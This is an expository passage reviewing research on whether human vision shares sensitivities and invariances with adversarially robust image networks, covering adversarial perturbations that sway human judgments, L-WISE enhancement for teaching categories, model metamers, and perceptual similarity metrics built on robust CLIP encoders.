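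In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to predict how a machine would label adversarial images, including television-like static and collages of features, and found that their answers reliably agreed with the machine's labels. But in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, and it dropped to near chance when the researchers controlled the choice of images and response options. Gaziv's targeted results on photographs of the nine original categories are harder to explain this way, because people chose the target more than half the time even though the original animal's name was among the options.

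### Small effects from ordinary networks

Perturbations from standard networks do affect people slightly, if the experiment is sensitive enough. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made recognition difficult by showing images for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns. Their 38 participants chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

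The researchers optimized each perturbation against ten ordinary networks at once, so that it wouldn't depend on the quirks of any one. Some networks had an extra input layer that blurred the outer parts of the image, as the eye does. Each colour value could change by up to 32 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, which is enough to be visible.

Such a perturbation could cause errors just by degrading the image. To control for this, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, which preserves its strength and texture but means it no longer lines up with the image. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later analyzed the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and found more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 4 to 9 percentage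 points, and the difference in means was 0.66 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures that belonged to neither of the two categories they could choose from. For example, people had to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog after it had been altered to look like a dog to the networks. They chose the networks' category more than half the time in all three pairs of categories. The bias was significant when they answered quickly but not when slowly. This is better evidence of a shared sensitivity than the extra errors are, because a loss of image quality wouldn't favour one of two wrong answers.

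Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit. They showed two altered versions of one photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Both versions came from the same picture, so its actual content couldn't decide the answer. They ran three such experiments, each with about 390 people and changes of up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps:

- In one, the networks found one version more typical of its true category and the other less typical. People leaned the same way, with a bias of 3 to 5 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing (these ranges are 95% confidence intervals).
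- Another compared a perturbation toward a wrong category with its mirror image. The bias was 5 to 7 points.
- The last compared perturbations toward two different wrong categories, such as sheep and chair. The bias was again 5 to 7 points.

The researchers asked about both wrong categories using the same pair of images. People's answers changed with the question, so they were not just picking the more distorted version.

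Even changes of at most 2 brightness steps had a reliable effect, with *d* between 0.18 and 0.20. If people's biases follow a normal distribution, a *d* of 0.18 means that about 57% of participants leaned in the predicted direction. On sheep-or-chair questions, people's choices matched the perturbation on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that wasn't used to design it. So people and ordinary networks are both sensitive to these perturbations, but the networks are far more so.

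Across these studies, robust networks had much larger effects on people:

| Study | Networks | Size of change, in brightness steps | Viewing | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | ten ordinary | up to 32 per value | 63–71 ms, then a mask | 4–9 points more errors than the flipped control |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | six ordinary | up to 2 per value | unlimited | 52% agreement, with 50% expected from guessing |
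| Gaziv and colleagues | one robust | about 20 per value, if spread evenly | 200 ms | 60% choose the target among nine labels |

The tasks differ too much to compare the effects exactly. But Elsayed and colleagues allowed larger changes to each colour value than an evenly spread budget of 30 would, and their brief presentations should have made people easier to influence. So perturbation size and viewing conditions are unlikely to explain the robust network's much larger effect. Gaziv and colleagues also compared standard and robust networks using the same task and budgets, and their results support this conclusion.

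Using vision transformers may also strengthen the effect, even without adversarial training. Veerabadran and colleagues compared images perturbed using convolutional networks and vision transformers, neither of which they had adversarially trained. When asked which image looked more like the target, people chose the transformer's version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance (*d* = 0.91). The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to choose images whose perturbations had more edges, though the correlation was only 0.16.

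### Whether the network just paints in the target

A sceptic could say that a perturbation of size 30 is large enough to draw a new object. If it adds a cat's face to an image of a dog, people who answer "cat" aren't making a perceptual error.

A perturbation budget of 30 is large enough to draw something in the image. It could turn 300 black pixels white, which would fill a square 17 pixels wide, or shift a tenth of the colour values by about 62 brightness steps each. It is ten times the budget used in training and almost a quarter of the median distance between two photographs.

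The effect of viewing time also gives the objection some support. Elsayed and colleagues argued that they had fooled people without changing what the image showed, because viewers with unlimited time generally still recognized the original object. Gaziv and colleagues found that disruption at a budget of 20 was much the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so many of these images probably do contain visible features of something else.

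But a large budget isn't enough to change what people see. Blending a photograph with a picture of the target also adds the target to the image. At a budget of 30 the blend is typically about 77% original and 23% target, yet people chose the target no more often than they did without the blend. Disruption with the standard network at the same budget barely affected them either. So if a perturbation made with the robust network adds part of a cat, it adds a part that people use to recognize cats.

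Random noise is a weaker control because it barely changes the image along the directions that people are sensitive to. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, a random perturbation of size 30 typically moves the image only about 30/√150,528, or 0.08, along any particular direction.

Painting can't easily explain the effects of very small perturbations. Even at 16 brightness steps, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made relatively few errors when naming the object in a perturbed image. The perturbations hadn't replaced the object, but they still influenced people's choices when comparing two versions of the image. Those effects were only a few percentage points. None of these experiments changed people's reports by a large amount using perturbations they couldn't see.

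### Helping people recognize and learn categories

The same method can make an image easier to recognize. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used a robust ResNet-50 to perturb images so that the correct category's *logit*, the network's raw score before conversion to a probability, increased. The perturbed image keeps its label but should show that category more clearly.

Sixty-two people saw animal photographs for 17 milliseconds each and chose among 16 categories. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original images to 84% on images enhanced with a perturbation budget of 20, with the largest gains on difficult images. Three ordinary enhancement methods, including the automatic setting in Adobe Lightroom, did not significantly change accuracy, although they altered the images more on average.

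The logit also predicted which images people would find difficult. Given one trial with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer, the image from the correct trial had the higher logit 72% of the time. Talbot and colleagues report that the logit predicts difficulty better than earlier measures do.

They then used both findings to teach people unfamiliar categories. L-WISE stands for Logit-Weighted Image Selection and Enhancement:

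1. Adversarially train a network on the categories to be taught.
2. Start the learner on images with high logits, enhanced with a budget of 8.
3. In each new block of 16 trials, allow harder images and halve the enhancement budget.
4. Use ordinary images for the last two of the eight training blocks.
5. Test the learner on new, unaltered images without feedback.

The learners sorted four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or healthy and precancerous colon tissue. Training took 20–23% less time than in the control groups, for the same number of trials. The reported improvement of 33–72% is in accuracy above chance, so the gains in percentage points are smaller. Test accuracy rose from 47% to 60% on moths and from 38% to 47% on skin lesions. Guessing would give 25% on both tasks.

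Additional groups received only part of the treatment:

| Training | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 47% | 38% |
| Enhancement only, gradually reduced | 58% | 45% |
| Enhancement only, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Image selection only, easy to hard | 49% | 44% |
| Image selection only, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Full L-WISE | 60% | 47% |

Enhancement worked without image selection, and it worked better when it faded over time. The full method was faster than fading enhancement alone, but not significantly more accurate.

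The learning results also bear on the painting objection. The test images were unaltered, so people must have learned something from the enhanced pictures that also occurs in real ones, such as the moth wing spots that the network had enlarged. None of these groups trained on images enhanced by a standard network, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain depends on adversarial training.

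Enhancement can also hide variation. At high budgets, pictures of benign moles all came to look like smooth, uniform blobs, whereas real moles vary. Talbot and colleagues warn that their skin images come mostly from people with pale skin, so enhancement could teach learners to expect melanoma to look as it does on pale skin. They call for more work on both problems before anyone uses the method in medical training.

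### From shared sensitivity to shared boundaries

A simplified calculation helps to show how much similarity transfer implies. Suppose that a person's preference for the original category over its rival is a number *m*, and that it changes in proportion to small image changes. Let *g<sub>P</sub>* be the person's gradient, the direction in which *m* rises fastest, and *g<sub>M</sub>* the network's. The network's most effective attack of size ε points against *g<sub>M</sub>*, so it lowers the person's preference by

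$$\varepsilon\,\|g_P\|\cos\theta,$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The person changes their answer when this exceeds *m*. For two random directions in pixel space, cos θ is typically about 1/388, or 0.003, and an attack would have almost no effect unless the person's gradient were extremely steep. The high success rate of robust perturbations therefore suggests that people and robust networks share sensitive directions to a degree far above chance.

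The overlap could still be small in absolute terms. If cos θ were 0.5, three quarters of the squared length of the person's gradient would come from the component perpendicular to the network's direction. The factor of two between people and the surrogate doesn't determine the angle, because it could also arise if people's gradients pointed the same way but were half as steep, or if people started with a stronger preference. The linear approximation is also inaccurate for real perturbations of size 30.

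The transfer of these changes from the network to people also doesn't show that the two draw the same category boundaries. Both might switch from dog to cat along one path through image space but disagree along most others. Gaziv and colleagues don't claim that robust networks find every small change that can alter a person's report, or that every change the networks find will alter one. The experiments also use the network to choose every path, so they would never test a change that people notice but that doesn't affect the network's output.

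## Model metamers and the invariances that models share with people

The perturbation experiments test whether people notice a change that alters a network's answer. In model metamer experiments, researchers instead synthesize an image that produces nearly the same activity in a network as a photograph does, then ask people what the image shows. If the network discards only information that people also discard, people should still see the photographed object in the synthesized image. If they see static, the network has discarded information that human vision uses.

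### From colour vision to networks

The word *metamer* comes from the study of colour, where it means one of two lights that differ physically but look identical. The human retina has three kinds of cone cell for daylight vision, and each kind responds to a weighted sum of the light at all wavelengths:

$$r_c=\int S_c(\lambda)\,I(\lambda)\,d\lambda,\qquad c=1,2,3$$

Here *I*(λ) is the light's intensity at wavelength λ, and *S<sub>c</sub>*(λ) is the sensitivity of cone type *c*. Two lights that produce the same three numbers look the same when viewed in the same conditions. A mixture of red and green can match a pure yellow, which is how an ordinary colour screen shows yellow. If a spectrum consists of intensities at 31 wavelengths, the three equations leave 28 independent ways of changing it that the cones can't register, and no later part of the brain can recover the difference.

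A stage of a network discards information in a similar way. The last stage of ResNet-50 before its final answer has 2,048 units, but the input image has 150,528 colour values. In a linear approximation, at least 148,480 independent directions of change in the image leave that stage unchanged. A network needs some of these *invariances*, because to recognize dogs it has to ignore a dog's position, its pose and the lighting. Metamers test whether people share the network's other invariances.

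Adversarial training targets only a network's sensitivity to image changes that people ignore, which is what makes adversarial examples possible. Unrecognizable metamers result from the opposite failure, in which the network is insensitive to changes that people notice. Because adversarial training makes a network less sensitive, there was no guarantee that it would help with metamers.

### Synthesizing a metamer

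Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, made metamers for networks that recognize images or speech. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the work to many more networks, including robust ones. Their procedure for images is:

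1. Run a photograph through the network and record the list of activations *A* at the chosen stage.
2. Start a new image as faint random noise around mid-grey.
3. Run the new image through the same network and record its activations *A*′.
4. Change the pixels by gradient descent to reduce the normalized distance between the two lists, keeping the network's weights fixed:

$$\frac{\|A-A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

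5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 24,000 rounds. Each round can move the image by an L2 distance of at most 1, and this limit halves every 3,000 rounds.
6. Keep the image only if it passes two checks. Its activations must match the photograph's far better than those of random pairs of images match each other, and the network must put both images in the same one of 16 categories.

The step limit hardly restricts where the search can go. The steps from all the rounds could add up to a distance of nearly 6,000, about fifteen times the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. An adversarial attack, by contrast, limits how far the image can move from its starting point.

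For the first check, Feather and colleagues compared each match with a million random pairs of training images. They measured the match with two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio, and a metamer had to pass on all three. If the magnitude of the error is a tenth of the magnitude of the photograph's activations, the signal-to-noise ratio is 20 decibels.

If two images produce the same activations at one stage of a network, they also match at every later stage, because later stages receive only that stage's output. The images can still differ at earlier stages. For example, they can differ greatly in their pixels and in the first few layers but match from halfway through the network onward. By making metamers for one stage after another, researchers can find where the network begins to lose information that people need to recognize the image.

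### Why recognition is the test

Feather and colleagues asked people to name the object in each model metamer. The classical test for colours, in which people judge whether two lights look identical, would be too strict for an object classifier. A person can notice that two pictures of a dog differ in hue, but a network trained only to name objects need not preserve hue.

If a stage of a network reproduces the part of human vision that supports object recognition, two images that match at that stage should also match in that part of the brain, and people should give them the same name. A single metamer that people reliably fail to recognize therefore shows that the stage isn't a complete account of human recognition. The stage's features may still exist in the brain, but the brain must use additional information to name objects.

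Passing the test proves much less on its own. A list of raw pixels would pass because its metamers would be identical to the photographs, and many early stages pass because their metamers look almost the same as the photographs. It would be more impressive if a late-stage metamer looked different from the photograph but still clearly showed the same kind of object.

### How recognition falls through a standard network

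Feather and colleagues used 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for 300 milliseconds, and clicked on one of 16 category icons. Chance accuracy was 6.25%. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, so seeing an original couldn't help them recognize its metamer. Across 12 online experiments, 270 people passed the attention checks, usually 20 to 23 per experiment. They named unaltered photographs about as accurately as participants in an earlier laboratory test, who scored 89%.

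The first experiment tested AlexNet, VGG-19, two ResNets and CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the ventral stream. Four of the five were then among the top 11 models on Brain-Score. For every network, people's recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage and was close to guessing at the latest stages. Most of the late-stage metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified the same metamers as accurately as the photographs.

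People can score near chance even when the category information has survived, for example if they consistently see cats as dogs. Feather and colleagues looked for such consistent errors in the answers of 104 people. At the late stages, the mistakes made by one half of the participants didn't predict those made by the other half.

In a second experiment, metamers also became unrecognizable for five networks trained on larger datasets, including two versions of CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures. The same was true of late-stage metamers from networks trained without category labels, although some of these networks had more recognizable metamers at middle stages. Networks trained on photographs with their textures replaced by those of paintings had metamers no more recognizable than those of ordinary networks.

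Poor optimization can't explain these results either. At the final stage, the average correlation between the activations of the metamer and the photograph exceeded 0.99 for 209 of the 219 network stages tested, and the quality of the match didn't predict whether people recognized the image.

### The gain from adversarial training

Engstrom and colleagues had found by eye that images matched to a target in a robust network's representation looked like the target. Feather and colleagues tested this with people, using three robust ResNet-50s and two robust AlexNets trained against perturbations with a maximum L2 size of 3 or a maximum L∞ size of 4/255 or 8/255. All five networks had much more recognizable metamers than the standard network with the same architecture.

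The gain was large, but people still recognized late-stage metamers from every robust network less often than photographs. Metamers from the final stage of an adversarially trained AlexNet were about as recognizable as those from the third of eight stages in an AlexNet trained on random perturbations. People did no better than chance on metamers from the final stage of that second network.

Recognition varied widely between images around this average. Everyone who saw certain metamers from the final stage of the robust AlexNet named them correctly, while no one correctly named certain other metamers from that stage, even though the original photographs of both were easy to recognize. Different groups of people largely agreed about which metamers were recognizable. Having people choose from 16 icons also inflates the scores, as the nine labels probably did for Gaziv and colleagues' noise images.

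Feather and colleagues ran two controls to test what produces the gain. In the first, they trained networks on random perturbations as large as the adversarial ones. This didn't give the same benefit, so the gain doesn't come merely from seeing altered images during training. In the second, they kept the standard AlexNet but added a roughness penalty to step 4 of the synthesis to discourage speckle. The metamers became more recognizable, but less so than those from the adversarially trained AlexNet, so removing speckle from the image isn't a substitute for changing the network.

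The two-feature example from the steering experiments suggests how making a network less sensitive can improve its metamers. Suppose a stage has one unit, which weights broad shape by 1 and fine texture by 3. A photograph with a shape value of 2 and a texture value of 0 produces an activation of 2. Starting from a blank image, gradient descent moves in the direction of the weights and stops at a shape value of 0.2 and a texture value of 0.6, where the activation is also 2 (0.2 + 3 × 0.6). The resulting image is a perfect metamer of the photograph but has only a tenth of its shape value.

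If adversarial training reduces the texture weight to zero, the same search can reach an activation of 2 only by restoring the whole shape. Real stages have thousands of units and aren't linear, so this is at most part of the explanation. But it fits the earlier evidence that robust networks respond less to changes off the manifold of natural images.

The effect also appears in hearing. Feather and colleagues asked people to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip from a list of 793 words. Late-stage metamers of standard speech networks sounded like noise. Adversarial training made these metamers easier to recognize in most cases, and it helped more when the perturbations altered the *cochleagram*, a representation of sound modelled on the output of the inner ear, than when they altered the raw sound wave. A similar change might also help in vision, since the perturbation budget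 doesn't have to apply to an image's pixels.

### Robustness and brain prediction are poor guides

Feather and colleagues tested whether more robust networks have more recognizable metamers at the final stage. They also compared recognizability with Brain-Score results for each of four visual areas, using the stage of each network that best predicted that area.

| Measure compared with people's recognition of metamers | Networks | Rank correlation |
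|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, standard and robust networks together | 26 | 0.73 |
| Robust accuracy, robust networks only | 25 | 0.31 (not significant) |
| Accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded photographs | 26 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Fit to V1 | 26 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Fit to V2 | 26 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Fit to V4 | 26 | 0.40 (not significant) |
| Fit to IT | 26 | 0.45 (not significant) |

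The first correlation mostly reflects the gap between the adversarially trained networks and the rest, a problem that also affects Kong and colleagues' correlation for V1. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training improves metamers, but that robustness itself doesn't cause the improvement. The second row is weaker evidence for the latter claim than it may seem, because a correlation of 0.31 across 25 networks is compatible with true values from roughly −0.1 to 0.6, which includes a moderate relationship.

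A comparison between two modified AlexNets is more convincing. LowpassAlexNet blurs its activations slightly before each step that reduces their resolution. Without the blur, keeping only every fourth value can make a fine pattern look like a coarse one, an error called *aliasing*. VOneAlexNet has a first stage that imitates V1. The two networks withstood standard attacks about equally well, and better than an ordinary AlexNet. Feather and colleagues also stopped LowpassAlexNet's training early, so that it was no more accurate than VOneAlexNet on ordinary photographs.

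People nevertheless recognized LowpassAlexNet's metamers far more often than VOneAlexNet's. VOneAlexNet was more robust to two other kinds of attack, so a hidden difference in robustness can't explain the result. The advantage was mainly at the middle stages, and the final-stage metamers improved little. Reducing aliasing seems to correct one source of invariances that people don't share, without affecting whatever goes wrong near the end of the network.

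The correlations with Brain-Score are low partly because most networks had similar scores, which leaves little variation to correlate with the metamer results. Measurement noise isn't the main reason, since the estimated noise ceiling for IT was 0.92. A regression onto neural responses can also ignore features that the network doesn't share with the brain, and it uses only natural or specially chosen test images, whereas metamer synthesis searches for images that reveal what information the network discards. A network can therefore predict IT responses to photographs well and still respond to static as it does to a photograph of a dog.

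### Invariances that belong to one model

If networks lose information because object recognition requires it, different networks should lose mostly the same information. A metamer made for one network should then also be a metamer for the others. A *model-specific invariance* is one network's insensitivity to a change that affects other networks trained for the same task.

To look for such invariances, Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to all the other networks they had tested. Like people, the other networks generally couldn't recognize metamers from late stages of a standard ResNet-50. They were much better at recognizing metamers from robust ResNet-50s. Across the 219 network stages, the average accuracy of the other networks closely tracked the accuracy of people. The same was true for speech, and both correlations were at least 0.86.

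The two-feature example can also show this if we add a second network that gives shape the same weight of 1 but responds to a different texture. The first network's metamer has a shape value of 0.2 and none of the second texture, so it produces an activation of 0.2 in the second network, compared with 2 for the photograph. A person who relies on shape also fails to recognize the metamer because its shape value is so low. All three recognize the photograph, but the metamer's texture makes up for its weak shape only in the first network.

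This suggests that adversarial training mostly removes invariances specific to individual networks. If it had instead added new ones, other networks would have recognized a trained network's metamers less well. The result doesn't show that people share the remaining invariances, however, because different networks could have the same fault, as Qian and colleagues' comparison with monkeys suggested.

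People might also have invariances specific to each individual. Nobody can test this directly, since making a metamer for someone would require access to the activity and connections of their visual system. If it were true, a network's own specific invariances would be less of a departure from human vision. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and reduced aliasing both reduce these invariances, so a recognition system doesn't need them to this degree.

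Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried to remove the quirks from the image instead of the network. They optimized an image to match a photograph's activations in several networks, taking ten gradient steps on each network in turn, for 4,000 rounds. They built separate groups of standard and robust convolutional networks and of standard and robust transformers, and matched activations 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through each network. About 25 networks not used in the synthesis then classified the resulting images.

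The groups of standard convolutional networks produced recognizable metamers even at the late stage, without adversarial training. The evaluating networks' accuracy averaged 48% for early-stage metamers, 55% for middle-stage ones and 42% for late-stage ones. In most of the researchers' previous experiments, late-stage accuracy had been below 20%. Groups of robust networks produced especially clear pictures, but other networks often failed to recognize the natural-looking metamers from groups of robust transformers.

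These results support the idea that different networks have different quirks, but some of the improvement has a simpler explanation. Matching four networks constrains the image more than matching one, which leaves fewer ways for it to differ from the photograph. With enough networks, only the photograph itself would remain. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare the group with a single network that imposes as many constraints.

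Lukas and colleagues also didn't test people, and relied instead on other networks, image-quality measures and their own inspection. The high correlation that Feather and colleagues found makes networks a reasonable first screen, but a limited one. Other networks correctly classified fewer than half of Lukas and colleagues' early-stage metamers, even though the pictures were recognizable. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge that small changes can make a network misclassify an image that people still identify easily.

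### The dispute over how to choose a metamer

A late stage has an enormous number of metamers for each photograph, and an experiment shows people only one or a few of them. Earlier work had reached conflicting conclusions. The 2019 metamer study found that late stages of standard networks shared little with human vision, while some researchers had made meaningful pictures from the late layers of similar networks. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, attribute most of the disagreement to the loss function used in the synthesis. They write it as

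$$L(x)=\frac{\|g(x_t)-g(x)\|}{\|g(x_t)\|}+\lambda R(x),$$

where *x<sub>t</sub>* is the photograph, *x* is the synthetic image and *g* gives the network's activations. The first term is the one that Feather and colleagues used. The second, the *regularizer*, decides which of the many possible metamers the search prefers, and λ sets its strength. Nanda and colleagues compare three choices:

- With no regularizer, *R* is zero and the search only has to match the activations.
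- A *human-leaning* regularizer penalizes roughness and high frequencies, which makes the image look more natural.
- An *adversarial* regularizer rewards the image for looking different from the photograph. It uses *R*(*x*) = −LPIPS(*x*, *x<sub>t</sub>*), where LPIPS is the image-difference measure that Srinivas and colleagues used.

The human-leaning version can make a standard network seem to share people's invariances, because some of the metamers' natural appearance comes from the regularizer. The adversarial version has the opposite effect and produced metamers that scored as unlike the photograph for almost every network, including robust ones. One metamer from a robust ResNet-50 looks nothing like its target.

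Nanda and colleagues recommend using no regularizer when comparing networks. Both kinds of regularizer hide the differences between networks, one by making their metamers look better and the other by making nearly all the metamers look bad. They used two tasks to test the unregularized metamers on people. In the first, three workers each judged whether a metamer looked more like the photograph or the noise the search had started from. In the second, workers matched each metamer to one of three photographs, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

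| Images and architecture | Closer to photograph, robust | Closer to photograph, standard | Correct match, robust | Correct match, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 93% | 0% | 96% | 33% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 5% | 99.5% | 38% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 96% | 0% | 92% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96% | 0.2% | 97% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 39% | 0.2% | 55% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, InceptionV3 | 82% | 0.2% | 84% | 38% |
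| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 99% | 10% | 98% | 42% |

The robust networks were trained against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 3 for ImageNet and 1 for CIFAR-10. The robust network did better in every pair, but the robust CIFAR-10 VGG16 still produced images that usually looked more like the starting noise than the photograph. When Nanda and colleagues made the ImageNet matching task harder by choosing three similar photographs, the robust ResNet-50 still scored 97%.

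These scores are higher than Feather and colleagues' results might suggest, because the tasks are easier. Even a trace of the original can make an image look more like it than like static, and participants could compare the metamer with the photograph on the screen. In Feather and colleagues' experiment, participants had to name the object after seeing the image for 300 milliseconds. In both studies, adversarial training helped a great deal, and the size of the remaining gap depends on how hard the task is.

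The claim about adversarial regularizers has weaker support because Nanda and colleagues didn't run a human survey on those images. They scored them with LPIPS, the same kind of measure that the synthesis was designed to raise, so the procedure itself partly produced the low scores. LPIPS also underrated robust networks in the ordinary test, where it placed the robust ResNet-50's metamers closer to the photograph only 54% of the time, compared with 99.5% for people. It ranked the networks roughly as people did, but its absolute scores aren't a good measure of human judgment.

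If people confirmed the result, it would still count against robust networks, because a network that shares all human invariances shouldn't have any unrecognizable metamers, however they are found. The adversarial loss is therefore useful for testing whether a network meets that strict standard, and the unregularized loss for comparing networks that don't. Even without a regularizer, the starting image and the route of gradient descent affect which metamers turn up. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that this could exaggerate or reduce the differences between networks, although it can't explain away the unrecognizable metamers themselves.

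Nanda and colleagues also used LPIPS to compare many training methods. Networks with *residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output, did best when the researchers combined adversarial training with label-free training similar to Momentum Contrast. These networks were usually less accurate than those trained with labels, so ranking by classification accuracy alone would have put a different method first.

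### Metamers in peripheral vision

Human vision also has large invariances away from the centre of gaze. A word that is easy to read when looked at directly becomes a jumble of letter-like strokes when it is far to one side among other words. One explanation is that the brain summarizes each patch of the periphery by its texture statistics, such as how often edges of particular orientations occur together, and loses the exact arrangement of the edges.

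Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, asked whether robust networks discard information similar to what human peripheral vision discards. They synthesized images to match the representations of photographs in a robust network, a standard network or a texture model of peripheral vision. Participants then tried to tell images apart at different distances from where they were looking. This task is closer to the classical metamer test than asking participants to name the object.

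As the images moved outward, people's ability to tell them apart fell to near chance for both the robust network and the texture model, and the two declined in similar ways within each participant. For the standard network, performance changed little across the visual field. This is evidence that the information a robust network discards is closer to what peripheral vision discards than the information a standard network discards. It's less clear that the robust network and the brain compute the same statistics, since two systems can both discard the exact position of an edge for different reasons. The comparison also suggests why a robust network's metamers can fail in Feather and colleagues' test, where people looked straight at them. An image may keep enough information to pass in peripheral vision but not at the centre of gaze.

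## Judgments of similarity and the straightening of movies

Metamers are almost zero distance apart inside a model. A model that matched human vision would also match the larger distances people perceive between most other pairs of images. Researchers test this with still images by asking people which of two images looks more like a third. With movies, they test whether successive frames follow the same kind of path in a model as in human perception.

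### Which of two images is closer

In a triplet test, people see a reference image and pick whichever of two alternatives looks more like it. The model's answer comes from its *embedding*, the list of numbers φ(*x*) that it produces for an image *x* at its output end. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

$$\mathrm{sim}(x_1,x_2)=\frac{\phi(x_1)\cdot\phi(x_2)}{\|\phi(x_1)\|\,\|\phi(x_2)\|},$$

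which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The quantity √(1 − sim) then serves as a *perceptual metric*, a distance that estimates how different two images look.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for a dog's pose (2 for sitting, 0 for standing) and one for its coat (1 for shaggy, 0 for smooth). The reference is a shaggy sitting dog, (2, 1). Alternative A is a smooth sitting dog, (2, 0), and alternative B is a shaggy standing dog, (0, 1). The cosine similarity to the reference is 0.89 for A and 0.45 for B, so the network's answer is A. A second network gives the coat three times the weight, so the embeddings become (2, 3), (2, 0) and (0, 3). The similarities are then 0.55 for A and 0.83 for B, and the answer is B. If people judge by pose, only the first network's answer matches theirs. An attacker who changed only the reference's coat value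 would have to raise it from 1 to more than 2 to reverse the first network's answer.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) compared standard and robust encoders on two sets of human judgments. NIGHTS contains high-resolution synthetic images that differ in ways such as pose, perspective, colour and number of items. BAPPS contains variously distorted patches of photographs, 64 pixels wide, and people judged which distorted version was closer to the original.

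The researchers started from existing versions of CLIP and of DINO, a network trained without labels, and made them robust by further training on ImageNet at an L∞ budget of 4/255. One method, TeCoA, is ordinary adversarial training with the category names as text. The other, FARE, uses no labels and keeps the embedding of a perturbed image close to the original network's embedding of the unaltered one:

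$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|^2\Big]$$

The table shows how often one CLIP encoder, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-B, agreed with people. The attacks changed the reference image by up to 4/255.

| Encoder | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
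| Robust (FARE) | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| Robust (TeCoA) | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| Standard, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.4% | 0.0% | 71.2% | 0.0% |
| Robust (FARE), fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |
| Robust (TeCoA), fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

Before any training on human judgments, every robust CLIP encoder agreed with people more often than its standard counterpart, by 3 to 7 percentage points on NIGHTS. DINO, which already scored 90.2%, gained less than a point. FARE's gain can't come merely from seeing more ImageNet photographs, because without perturbations its loss would be zero from the start.

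The same training lowered CLIP's accuracy at naming objects. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that mean little to people and so emphasizes those that matter for similarity. But robustness alone doesn't make a good metric. An adversarially trained version of LPIPS, built on the much older AlexNet, agreed with people on only 71.6% of NIGHTS triplets.

Fine-tuning on NIGHTS removed the robust encoders' advantage on unaltered NIGHTS images, so a few points of better agreement may reflect how a network weights its features more than which features it has. Robust encoders kept their lead on BAPPS, but fine-tuning made the FARE encoder worse at detecting sexual images by finding the most similar labelled image. It caught 92.2% before fine-tuning and 85.0% after. The researchers conclude that a metric can overfit to triplet judgments, which cover a narrow range of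 image changes. A triplet test also checks only the order of two distances, so similarities of 0.89 and 0.45 count the same as 0.51 and 0.50.

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 0.0% under attack means that the attacker could reverse essentially every correct answer. This part of the test assumes that the attack wouldn't change people's choices, which is roughly right for changes this small, but Veerabadran and colleagues found that even changes of 2 brightness steps shifted people's comparisons slightly. BAPPS is probably harder to defend because its alternatives often differ only by subtle distortions, so the attacker has only a small difference to overcome.

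### The path of a movie

A movie traces a path through the space of images, with one point for each frame. Let *x<sub>t</sub>* be frame *t*, either as pixels or as the activations of a layer. The *curvature* at that frame is the angle between the step into it and the step out of it:

$$v_t=x_t-x_{t-1},\qquad c_t=\arccos\!\left(\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}\right)$$

Researchers average this angle over the movie. In a movie three pixels wide, a bright dot that moves one pixel to the right per frame produces the frames (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The steps between frames are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Their dot product is −1 and each has length √2, so the cosine of the angle between them is −1/2 and the curvature is 120°. A representation that holds only the dot's position takes the values 1, 2 and 3, and its curvature is 0°.

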